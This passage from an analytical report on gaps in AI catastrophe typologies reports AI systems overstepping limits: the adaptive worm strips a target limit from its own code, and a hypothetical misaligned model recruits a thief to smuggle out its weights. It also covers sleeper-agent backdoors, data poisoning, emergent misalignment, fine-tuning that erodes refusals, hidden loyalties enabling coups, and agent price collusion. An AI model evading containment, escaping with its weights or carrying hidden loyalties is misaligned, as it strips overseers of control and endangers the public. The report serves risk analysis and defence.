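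NotPetya disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reached organisations in 65 countries, including Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, one victim was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. It lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month.

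According to EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, the White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, could trace only about $4.9 billion to particular victims. The estimates differ even for much the same companies. Johansmeyer puts the losses of the drug company Merck and of FedEx, including its subsidiary TNT, at about $2.7 billion, while the Department of Justice puts those of TNT, Heritage Valley and a large drug manufacturer, presumably Merck, at nearly $1 billion. By Johansmeyer's count, Ukraine had about 75% of the infections but at most $560 million of the losses, so most of the financial damage fell on companies elsewhere.

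Whether those companies were bystanders depends on what Sandworm wanted. Maschmeyer argues that the scale was accidental, because the hackers could hardly have mapped in advance how the malware would cross hundreds of thousands of systems almost at once. An analyst at the security company ESET concluded that the hackers had underestimated how well it would spread. Others interpret NotPetya as a warning to foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine. If they are right, the harm to companies such as FedEx was intended, and the removal test would classify most of the case as misuse.

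The second interpretation doesn't easily explain why NotPetya hit Rosneft or a hospital in Pennsylvania. Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, also supports Maschmeyer's view. It was released four months later, after twelve months of development compared with NotPetya's six, and hit only about 200 targets. It used much of the same code as NotPetya, but it spread only when someone clicked to install it, and its encryption was reversible. Hackers satisfied with how NotPetya had spread would have had little reason to add these limits.

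A defence built only for misuse fails to protect organisations the attacker wasn't targeting. Heritage Valley could have listed everyone with a motive to attack it and never thought of the Russian military. Defences built only for accidents fail earlier, when the update arrives, because accident planners usually assume that faults occur at random and that a known supplier's updates aren't malicious. They may therefore rely on a backup that the same malware can reach.

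Attackers can also misjudge how far malware will spread because small errors have large effects. Suppose each infected machine infects R others on average. If R is below 1, a single infection leads to this many infections in total:

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

Suppose each infected machine infects R others on average. An attacker who starts with one infected machine and thinks R is 0.9 expects a total of ten. If R is really 0.99, the average total is 100. If R is above 1, the malware can keep spreading until it runs short of vulnerable machines or somebody stops it. To limit the spread, the attacker therefore has to estimate R very accurately for networks he has never seen.

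### What AI agents change

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so R falls as people patch the weaknesses those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that instead uses a small open language model to devise an attack for each machine it finds. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, on average. It also used published warnings to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

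The worm runs its model on the machines it has taken over, so no AI company can cut off its access, and removing any one machine won't stop it. This also makes the worm hard for the attacker to stop. If such a worm spread beyond the target network, the attacker couldn't recall it without having built in a way to do so.

The laboratory was an easy environment for the worm because the researchers had given every machine a weakness. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, a security executive, points out that real networks are "messy", with inconsistent settings and security tools that get in the way. But a criminal would presumably try to hide the worm, which Guan and colleagues deliberately did not do.

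Real attackers already leave a good deal of work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. AI carried out attack work itself, rather than just assisting a person, in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Only 25 of the 289 attacks ran on their own. The database counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from greater attention.

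In November 2026, Google described what it considers the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited weaknesses without human intervention. The system studied new security updates to work out what they fixed, then developed attacks on those weaknesses, according to Kumari in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools are fast but leave obvious traces. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) counts five attacks with AI agents in Switzerland, four of which succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

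Attackers may give their AI agents little direction. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites* relays a security researcher's account of a hacker who gave his agents instructions in Chinese, each under 100 characters long. The agents spent hours searching for weaknesses on their own, and each successful breach cost roughly $50. Such short instructions leave little room to say whom the agents should not harm.

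None of these reports describes an attack that spread far beyond its intended victims, so the only evidence for an AI version of NotPetya comes from the laboratory. Agents might even help attackers limit the damage to their intended victims. Maschmeyer argues generally that hackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another, and BadRabbit's limits came with a much longer preparation time. An agent that could check who owns a machine before attacking it might provide some of that control with little effort. But attackers might not bother with such checks, especially if they don't care who else gets hurt.

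### Accidents inside a harmful programme

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and found that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

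The work on a biological weapon was deliberate, the weapon's release was unintended, and the deaths required both. Deterrence against using such a weapon could not have prevented them, because nobody decided to use it. Ordinary safety inspections might have helped, but outside inspectors would have had no access, because the programme was secret and banned by a treaty the Soviet Union had joined.

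The AI counterpart is a military or criminal system that fails while people are building or testing it. This could happen if attackers test on real networks, where a mistake isn't contained as it might be in a laboratory. While preparing NotPetya, Sandworm tried out its new way of spreading malware on two financial institutions. In May 2017 it also sent a separate program, XData, through the M.E.Doc server. XData infected 134 victims, and Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian security expert, suspects that it was partly a trial run.

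Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that Guan and colleagues' worm removed a limit on its targets from its own code without being told to. The researchers had also put controls outside the worm, in the system that ran the test network, but a criminal group in a hurry might have relied on the limit in the code alone. Even well-funded developers had already failed to contain their agents in the authorised tests of 2026.

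A failure inside a harmful programme often reduces the harm. In December 2016 Sandworm attacked part of Kyiv's power grid with malware that could have caused lasting damage to equipment. The hackers got the network addresses wrong, so the malware's most dangerous part didn't work, and engineers restored power in 75 minutes. An accident is more worrying if the system can continue without its operators, as spores in the wind or a self-copying program can.

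A military AI catastrophe of this kind is still conjecture, but current defences would probably be weak against one. An AI company that checks its customers for criminal intent has little reason to reject a defence ministry, and civilian safety rules often don't apply to the ministry. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A military safety team may test whether a weapon hits its target without considering what would happen if an unfinished version got out.

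### Accidents that give attackers a capability

NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)*, the US National Security Agency may have developed EternalBlue. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it, and Russian military intelligence then used it in NotPetya. Columbia SIPA (2022) reports that another worm, WannaCry, had used the same exploit in May 2017, spreading to as many as 10,000 computers an hour and causing about $4 billion in losses. When NotPetya followed a month later, many computers still lacked the patch for the vulnerability. NotPetya also used a tool called Mimikatz to reach computers without that vulnerability.

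If the agency did develop EternalBlue, it lost control of a weapon it had built on purpose, and its enemies could use that weapon without having to develop it. A defence against misuse by the agency's own staff would not have prevented this. Accident planning could have made a leak less likely but could not have undone one, and the later harm depended on what outsiders chose to do.

**Leaked weights** cause the same problem for AI. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum. No catastrophe followed, and Meta later released much of the next generation of LLaMA models openly. The danger of a leak depends on how far ahead the leaked model is of those attackers can already download. It could be much greater if the developer had withheld the model because of its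 hacking ability.

Once outsiders have a model's weights, many defences against misuse stop working. The developer can no longer vet users, monitor what they ask or close their accounts. Attackers can also retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse.

**Fine-tuning on harmless data** can weaken a model's safeguards without any attacker. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it several hundred harmful requests. The share of clearly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For a small Llama 2 chat model, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. These models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but later studies have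 also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes a model on its customer service records. A misuse check finds that the customer is reputable and the training data contains no dangerous text. An accident check finds that the model answers questions about prescriptions correctly. Neither check tests whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. If fine-tuning has weakened those refusals, an attacker could use the pharmacy's public chatbot to get help that the original model would have refused to give.

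**Unnoticed capabilities** are the hardest to guard against, because a developer may release a model that has one without knowing it. Guan and colleagues write that earlier evaluators had dismissed small open models as too weak for serious hacking or self-replication. They think the models could already reason well enough but lacked technical knowledge, which the software around a model can supply. If so, anyone who built better software could already have gotten some of these dangerous capabilities from the models.

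*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an open model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on a single high-end processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts. GPT-5.4 did equally well, while the older GPT-5 never succeeded. Anyone who had already downloaded Qwen's weights would still have them after its developer learned of this result.

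Software for security testing is a related case. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports an FBI warning that criminals have used ARTEX, an open framework for automated testing, since at least August 2026. The targets include energy and healthcare organisations, and the FBI says ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks. The release was deliberate and some abuse was predictable, so this is closer to recklessness or negligence than to an unforeseeable accident.

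### Changes that go further than their author wanted

A malicious or careless person can also change an AI system with much larger effects than they intended. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a secret trigger in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. This suggests that a very large training set gives less protection than one might expect. However, the trigger only made the models produce nonsense, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a large model dangerous.

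Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered an unintended change that they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. In some answers, the fine-tuned model recommended violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

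Two controls help explain the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the assistant, and in the main experiment they suggest that it quietly harms the people it works for.

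Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in several families of models, using bad advice, training that rewards cheating, and even examples that each look harmless. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that dishonesty spread to other subjects when only 1–5% of the training data was contaminated.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a villain's character, which the training strengthens. Some experiments support this. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that found "misaligned persona" features inside models, whose activity predicts the bad behaviour and can be used to control it. Other explanations emphasise the intentions implied by the data, or the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested these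 explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet choose between them.

The measured rates are also less reliable than they look. Most studies ask fewer than about fifty questions and have another language model judge the answers. The rate can change substantially with a different judge or threshold. A damaged model may also give bad answers because it has become less capable. Domingues and colleagues tried to separate these effects by testing eight models on 3,202 items after training each on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. Fine-tuning in general is therefore unlikely to have caused the bad answers, although they trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Models with the same overall rate could also misbehave in different ways, such as giving dangerous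 advice or deceiving users.

Consider an attacker who poisons a company's coding assistant because he wants flaws that he can exploit later. If the assistant generalises as GPT-4o did, it may also start to deceive users or give them dangerous advice, which could expose his plan and which he gains nothing from. The company's security team, looking for misuse, might find the poisoned examples, repair the flawed code and leave the changed model in service. Its safety team might test the model on ordinary questions and miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some attempted cures for emergent misalignment produce exactly such models, which pass standard tests and misbehave later. (An insider who builds in a hidden loyalty poses a different problem, because the model then does what its author wants.)

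Real cases have so far been brief and fairly mild. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. The company blamed an update that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and that was live for about 16 hours. Because the problem came from instructions rather than training, xAI could fix it by removing them. A change in the model's weights would have been harder to find and reverse.

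### A misaligned system that recruits a person

In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned AI system gets a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. This reverses the usual roles, because the system makes the plan and the person helps carry it out, perhaps believing throughout that he is in charge. The system would first need a way to reach people outside the company. It would then have to find someone with a motive to help, such as a thief who wants a powerful model, and tell him how to get past the company's security.

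A misuse team would examine the thief's requests but might not ask who had suggested them. A team that monitors the model for misalignment might see only an ordinary-looking conversation, because the thief takes the harmful steps himself. The company could narrow this gap by comparing the two teams' records to find contact between a suspicious user and a suspicious model.

This path is conjecture. The nearest real event is probably one in AISI's tests, where an agent tried to get malicious code past a software maintainer. But the maintainer was innocent, and the agent was pursuing a task that people had given it. Air and colleagues' results make part of the path more plausible, since their best model, Opus 4.6, installed a working copy of an open model in 81% of attempts. But anyone can download those weights. Getting a developer's most closely guarded weights out of a secure data centre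 would be much harder, which is one reason a system might seek human help.

### What would make each path catastrophic

NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, a tenth of the financial loss that counted as a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey. Johansmeyer argues that the world absorbed this loss easily, and estimates the damage to Russia at perhaps $245 million, though he admits that parts of this calculation are arbitrary. He concludes that governments worry too much about cyberattacks spreading beyond their intended targets. That may be right for the malware of 2017, but the record contains few large attacks and no AI worm that adapts to its targets.

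| Path | Best evidence so far | What would make it catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| An attack spreads past its target | A real precedent in NotPetya; AI-driven spread only in a laboratory | Hospitals, power and water share weaknesses, and the malware also destroys the means of recovery |
| An accident occurs inside a harmful programme | A real precedent in Sverdlovsk; small failures in AI tests | The escaped system keeps acting without its operators, and secrecy delays the response |
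| An accident gives attackers a capability | Real precedents in EternalBlue and LLaMA; measured losses of safeguards | The capability is far ahead of what attackers already have, and defenders need months to catch up |
| A narrow change makes a system broadly misaligned | Laboratory experiments and brief real cases such as Grok | The same altered model runs in many essential services and passes its tests |
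| A misaligned system recruits a malicious person | Conjecture | A very capable system gains computers that its developer can't switch off |

A single event can also follow two of these paths. EternalBlue leaked before Sandworm used it, so NotPetya was both an attack that went out of control and the result of someone else's leaked exploit. Treating the two paths as independent would probably underestimate the risk, because a leaked capability gives more attackers the chance to lose control of it.

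## Other catastrophic risks that common typologies leave out or treat thinly

NotPetya and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak each began with an event that investigators could date. Some proposed AI catastrophes have no such beginning, because the harm builds up over years or comes from many systems acting together. Others have a clear event, but the people in charge of the AI cause it, or the victims are AI systems.

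### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, typically a superintelligent system seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

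Her example takes place in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust hampers every attempt to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

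A list of single events would probably include this as a cyberattack, rated by the damage it would do today. The same attack on a society with trusted institutions and money to spare might cause a few terrible weeks. The list would also include the earlier harms, but with low ratings, because a society can survive any one of them.

A small calculation shows how much the combination can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can cope with two major crises at once but not with three. Crises begin independently, once every two years on average, and each takes a year to resolve. The number under way at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, and the chance of three or more is

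1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%

Now suppose that AI doubles the frequency of crises and that tired institutions take twice as long to resolve each one. The mean rises to 2:

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2) ≈ 32%

The society now spends about 22 times as much time overwhelmed, although it can still survive any one of these crises if it happens alone. If crises also cause one another, as they do in Kasirzadeh's example, they will cluster even more.

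Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives more concrete reasons why a society might recover more slowly. His model has three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. To support the second claim, he describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with anything else:

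- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, which weakens governments.
- Frequent attacks and accidents could use up money, staff and patience, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people could buy protection from the harms and so have less reason to stop them.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing that there is a problem.

Bales sees three routes from there to catastrophe. A small group could accumulate extreme power, people could hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, or a power-seeking AI system could take over. Institutional exhaustion matters even to someone who worries only about takeover, because a system that would fail against today's institutions might succeed against exhausted ones.

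Bales sorts the individual harms into Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories of misuse, accident and structural risk (he calls the last "systemic"). Every harm he discusses fits one of the three, but the combination fits no existing category, which is the first of the five kinds of gap. This gap is easy to overlook because each individual harm does have a category.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid became a global emergency. This only partly answers the objection. Covid shows that a local problem can reach everyone, but most economies recovered within a few years, and a catastrophe is existential only if nobody can recover.

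Jedlička (2026) makes probably the strongest objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that scenarios of gradual catastrophe include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better, even though people who see their society deteriorating tend to organise against the cause. Bales accepts that this could happen, for example if a dramatic AI accident led to careful regulation that also reduced other harms. He leaves such cases out because he wants to study how things could go badly wrong.

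In the calculation above, successful opposition would make crises rarer or shorter, but nobody knows whether this would happen quickly enough. Jedlička expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI, and that the mere anticipation of very advanced systems might be enough to start it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needn't involve any crisis. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though less visibly, that none of these systems can run without people. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him.

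That dependence would weaken if AI did most of the work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies mostly produce what workers want and can afford. If companies replace those workers, the money will go elsewhere. Governments could become like oil states, which can neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil. With automated police and armies, governments would also no longer need soldiers who can refuse orders.

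Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments try to correct the economy, or voters try to correct governments, they can just move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their work. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did.

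People could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked, so a test for misalignment could find nothing wrong. In the milder version, people stay rich as this happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic means of regaining their influence. This condition is useful because, without it, a loss that lasted only a decade might count.

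*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment isn't really a separate risk. People who lose their wages can still own shares, AI systems can invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. This suggests that wealth would become more concentrated, but it doesn't explain how everyone could lose power. If AI systems are truthful and do what their owners want, they will warn presidents and chief executives who are about to lose control, and these people are few enough to coordinate. The convincing scenarios therefore involve either misaligned AI or a small group with too much power. The commentary's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of these.

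This is a good argument against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but a weaker one against having the category. The commentary accepts that markets, culture and politics could take power away from most people without anyone planning it, and that this differs from a coup. A defence designed to detect plotters would miss it. The argument about shares also assumes that states will keep protecting the property of people they no longer need, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

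The commentary also suggests leaving the problem until later, since people facing a slow process have time to understand it and will have better AI to help them. That works only if they notice the process in time. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

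Typologies do mention this risk. Chin codes it as one of six, under the name "gradual loss of control", and classifies it as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. Chin traces a path from widespread use of AI to job losses and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. That covers the economic part but not how the economy interacts with culture and the state. Google DeepMind's plan mentions the risk briefly under structural risks. That heading is too broad to show what it contains, which is the fifth kind of gap.

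The idea also needs more work before anyone could use it to classify cases reliably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller version in how individuals use language models, and treats the version described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural. It also suggests that the two may be linked. If people working with AI outcompete people working without it, but their work expresses values they wouldn't have chosen, then important work could drift away from human values long before AI systems do that work by themselves.

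### Many AI systems at once

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into three types, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. To illustrate all three, suppose that AI agents manage the response to the malware that closed several hospitals.

In **miscoordination**, agents share a goal but fail to work together. Several ambulance services' agents might each send patients to the nearest open hospital and together overwhelm it. In **conflict**, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two hospitals' purchasing agents might bid against each other for emergency generators until neither hospital can pay its staff. In **collusion**, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when rival suppliers' agents keep the price of generators high.

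Testing one ambulance agent by itself wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would make a sensible choice every time. Making each agent do what its owner wants wouldn't prevent the bidding war either, because the owners want different things. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including networks in which a small change in the connections between agents greatly alters the group's behavior, and feedback between systems that keep adapting to one another.

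*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measures collusion in simulated markets where agents running on a language model repeatedly set prices. The experiments include ten runs for each market size.

| Number of sellers | Average rounds before lasting collusion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 195 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 4 | 542 |
| 5 | None within 1,000 rounds |

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran a pilot study of whether replacing the agents ends the collusion. Two agents running on GPT-6-Luna competed in each of five markets, where the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would charge $1.93. The study counted agents as colluding when both charged between $1.70 and about $2.32. Collusion formed in three markets, and prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly price.

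The researchers then ran each of the three colluding markets for ten more periods, or 30 in all. With the original agents, both prices stayed in that range in all 30 periods. With one new agent, they stayed there in nine, and with two new agents, in only one. But the new agents began by charging more than a monopolist would, so a regulator who replaced the original agents to stop the collusion would have made things worse for customers. Three markets are too few to show how common this is.

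The best objection also comes from these experiments. High prices aren't a catastrophe, and collusion became harder as the number of sellers grew, so larger groups of agents may be worse at conspiring. That is somewhat reassuring about markets, but hundreds of OpenAI agents still joined the attack on Hugging Face. Miscoordination may well get worse as more agents take part.

No known failure of this type has come close to a catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that groups of advanced agents are still fairly rare and often work in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. They worry about what will happen as agents move into energy, transport and military decision-making.

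In the DeepMind scheme this is the fourth kind of gap, because harm from interacting AI systems counts as structural and the plan leaves structural risks to others. Leaving this one to others makes less sense than it does for most structural risks, because a developer can at least run many copies of its own agents together before release, the sort of test Hammond and colleagues recommend.

### Seizure of power by the people who control AI

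Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could allow a very small group to take over a country. In the past, a takeover required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems could do their work instead. The report describes three developments that would make a coup easier: leaders replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, somebody builds a hidden loyalty into widely used systems, or a few people have exclusive access to much more capable AI than anyone else.

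In a hypothetical case of hidden loyalty, a senior engineer secretly trains a model to serve his interests but behave normally until it has a good opportunity. The model passes its tests, and the company sells it to ministries and the army. The model also helps train the next one and passes the loyalty on. When the engineer acts, systems throughout the government help him or quietly fail to stop him.

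Nobody has shown that this whole sequence is possible, but researchers have demonstrated one part of it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A trigger like this is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, which would require a model to recognise opportunities that its trainer hadn't foreseen.

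Definitions of misuse that centre on outside users, such as the one in the DeepMind scheme, don't cover a plot by the developer's own managers. A lone engineer, unlike the managers, acts against the company's wishes, but he isn't a customer either, so he wouldn't show up in checks on customers.

The omission matters because the managers who might misuse a model also control the usual defences against misuse. They decide which customers to vet, whose requests to monitor and what the model will refuse. Keeping the most capable models away from the public is a sensible precaution against terrorists, but it could also help these managers by giving a few insiders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse includes managers, but a company could adopt it and still aim every check at its customers.

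The strongest objection is that the plan would be hard to carry out. The plotters would have to hide it from their colleagues, stay well ahead of rival companies and foreign governments, and control enough physical force to hold a country. People still command most of that force. Bales begins his model by assuming that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, and only later considers how that could change.

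This makes an early coup unlikely, but automation would remove most of the obstacles. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, security forces restrain governments because their members can refuse orders or change sides. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much of the army and police is run by AI systems, and on who can change those systems' instructions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers coups more worrying than gradual disempowerment because they would leave power in even fewer hands.

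### Mistreatment of AI systems

The last candidate is a risk only if some AI systems can have experiences that are good or bad for them, which may never be the case. If they can, the number of victims could be enormous, because software is easy to copy. Hammond and colleagues observe that a developer can run millions of instances of a single trained model. If a model suffered while doing a routine task, every instance that did the task might suffer too.

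*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. It doesn't claim that any system is conscious now, but it argues that companies should start assessing the question. Some other researchers believe consciousness depends on being alive, in which case software running on ordinary computers could never suffer.

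No accepted test can establish whether an AI system can suffer. A language model has learned from human writing, so it could produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it felt any. Every catastrophe discussed here is uncertain, so uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to leave a risk off a list. But AI systems could suffer for decades without anyone being able to confirm it, whereas everyone would know if malware closed a country's hospitals.

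People who agree that AI systems might suffer can still disagree about whether this would count as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh defines existential risk by what happens to humanity. She describes this as a pragmatic choice that doesn't lessen the moral importance of other sentient beings, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader definition, which covers all intelligent life originating on Earth. AI suffering would not meet the first definition, however many systems suffered. It might not meet the second unless it also ruined the long-term prospects of such life. Saeri and colleagues' severity scale did not cover AI suffering.

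A more serious objection is that people might give rights to systems that feel nothing, which could make it harder to shut down or retrain a dangerous one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical society in which enthusiasm for AI rights helps people justify giving ever more resources to AI systems that do nothing of value. This is a good reason to be careful about granting rights, but it doesn't count much against listing the risk, because a typology can state that the risk depends on AI systems being able to feel and let readers judge how likely that is. Most catastrophic typologies currently exclude the subject because they define harm as harm to people, which is another example of the fourth kind of gap.

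### Which of these are really missing

Researchers have written about all of these risks, but someone who relied on a widely used list might not find them. The next table compares the risks with the headings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the subdomains of the MIT repository. A risk marked "no heading" may still come up in the text under another heading.

| Candidate | International AI Safety Report 2026 | MIT subdomains | Result |
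|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that add up | No heading | None for combinations | Parts named, combination absent |
| Gradual disempowerment | Spread over loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy | Spread over three subdomains | Named but undeveloped |
| Interacting AI systems | No heading | Its own subdomain | Named but undeveloped |
| Seizure of power by insiders | Fits the definition of misuse, but has no heading | Fits under centralisation of power | Room for it, but the mechanism is hidden |
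| Mistreatment of AI systems | No heading | Its own subdomain | Absent from one, named in the other |

Existing typologies therefore cover most of these risks at least partly. Two have their own subdomains in the MIT repository, although few of its documents mention either. Gradual disempowerment falls under three subdomains: loss of human agency and autonomy, centralisation of power, and the devaluation of human effort. Together these cover most of its elements, but a reader would still have to work out that a loss of influence in one area can cause losses in the others.

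Insider coups are harder to find in these typologies than the table suggests. Bengio and colleagues define misuse broadly enough to include acts by a company's own managers, but under that heading they discuss only crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. A successful coup wouldn't count as loss of control either, because the plotters would still control the AI. The MIT subdomain on power also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so someone could mark it as covered after thinking only about rich companies and poor countries.

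Only the combination of separate harms is missing from both sets of headings, and adding a "combinations" heading wouldn't help much, because a team still wouldn't know which harms to examine together. A team could reasonably screen all 276 pairs of the 24 MIT subdomains, but there are also 2,024 groups of three. To choose among these combinations, Bales suggests concentrating on harms that give a few people too much power or weaken a society's ability to respond, since these could make almost any other harm worse.

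## How gaps affect research, company policy and law

Searching for dangerous combinations of harms takes staff and money, which companies and governments tend to assign by category. This suggests that a risk missing from a typology would get neither those resources nor the safeguards that a category makes possible. Once a risk has a category, people can agree on a definition, and researchers can build a test for it. A company can then set a threshold, meaning a test result that obliges it to act, and make a team responsible. Eventually a legislature may make these steps a legal duty.

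OpenAI's handling of cyberattacks shows the sequence working. Cybersecurity is one of three categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the category's "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many Astra and cyber projects stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. But these steps came only weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the threshold was probably not the only reason for them.

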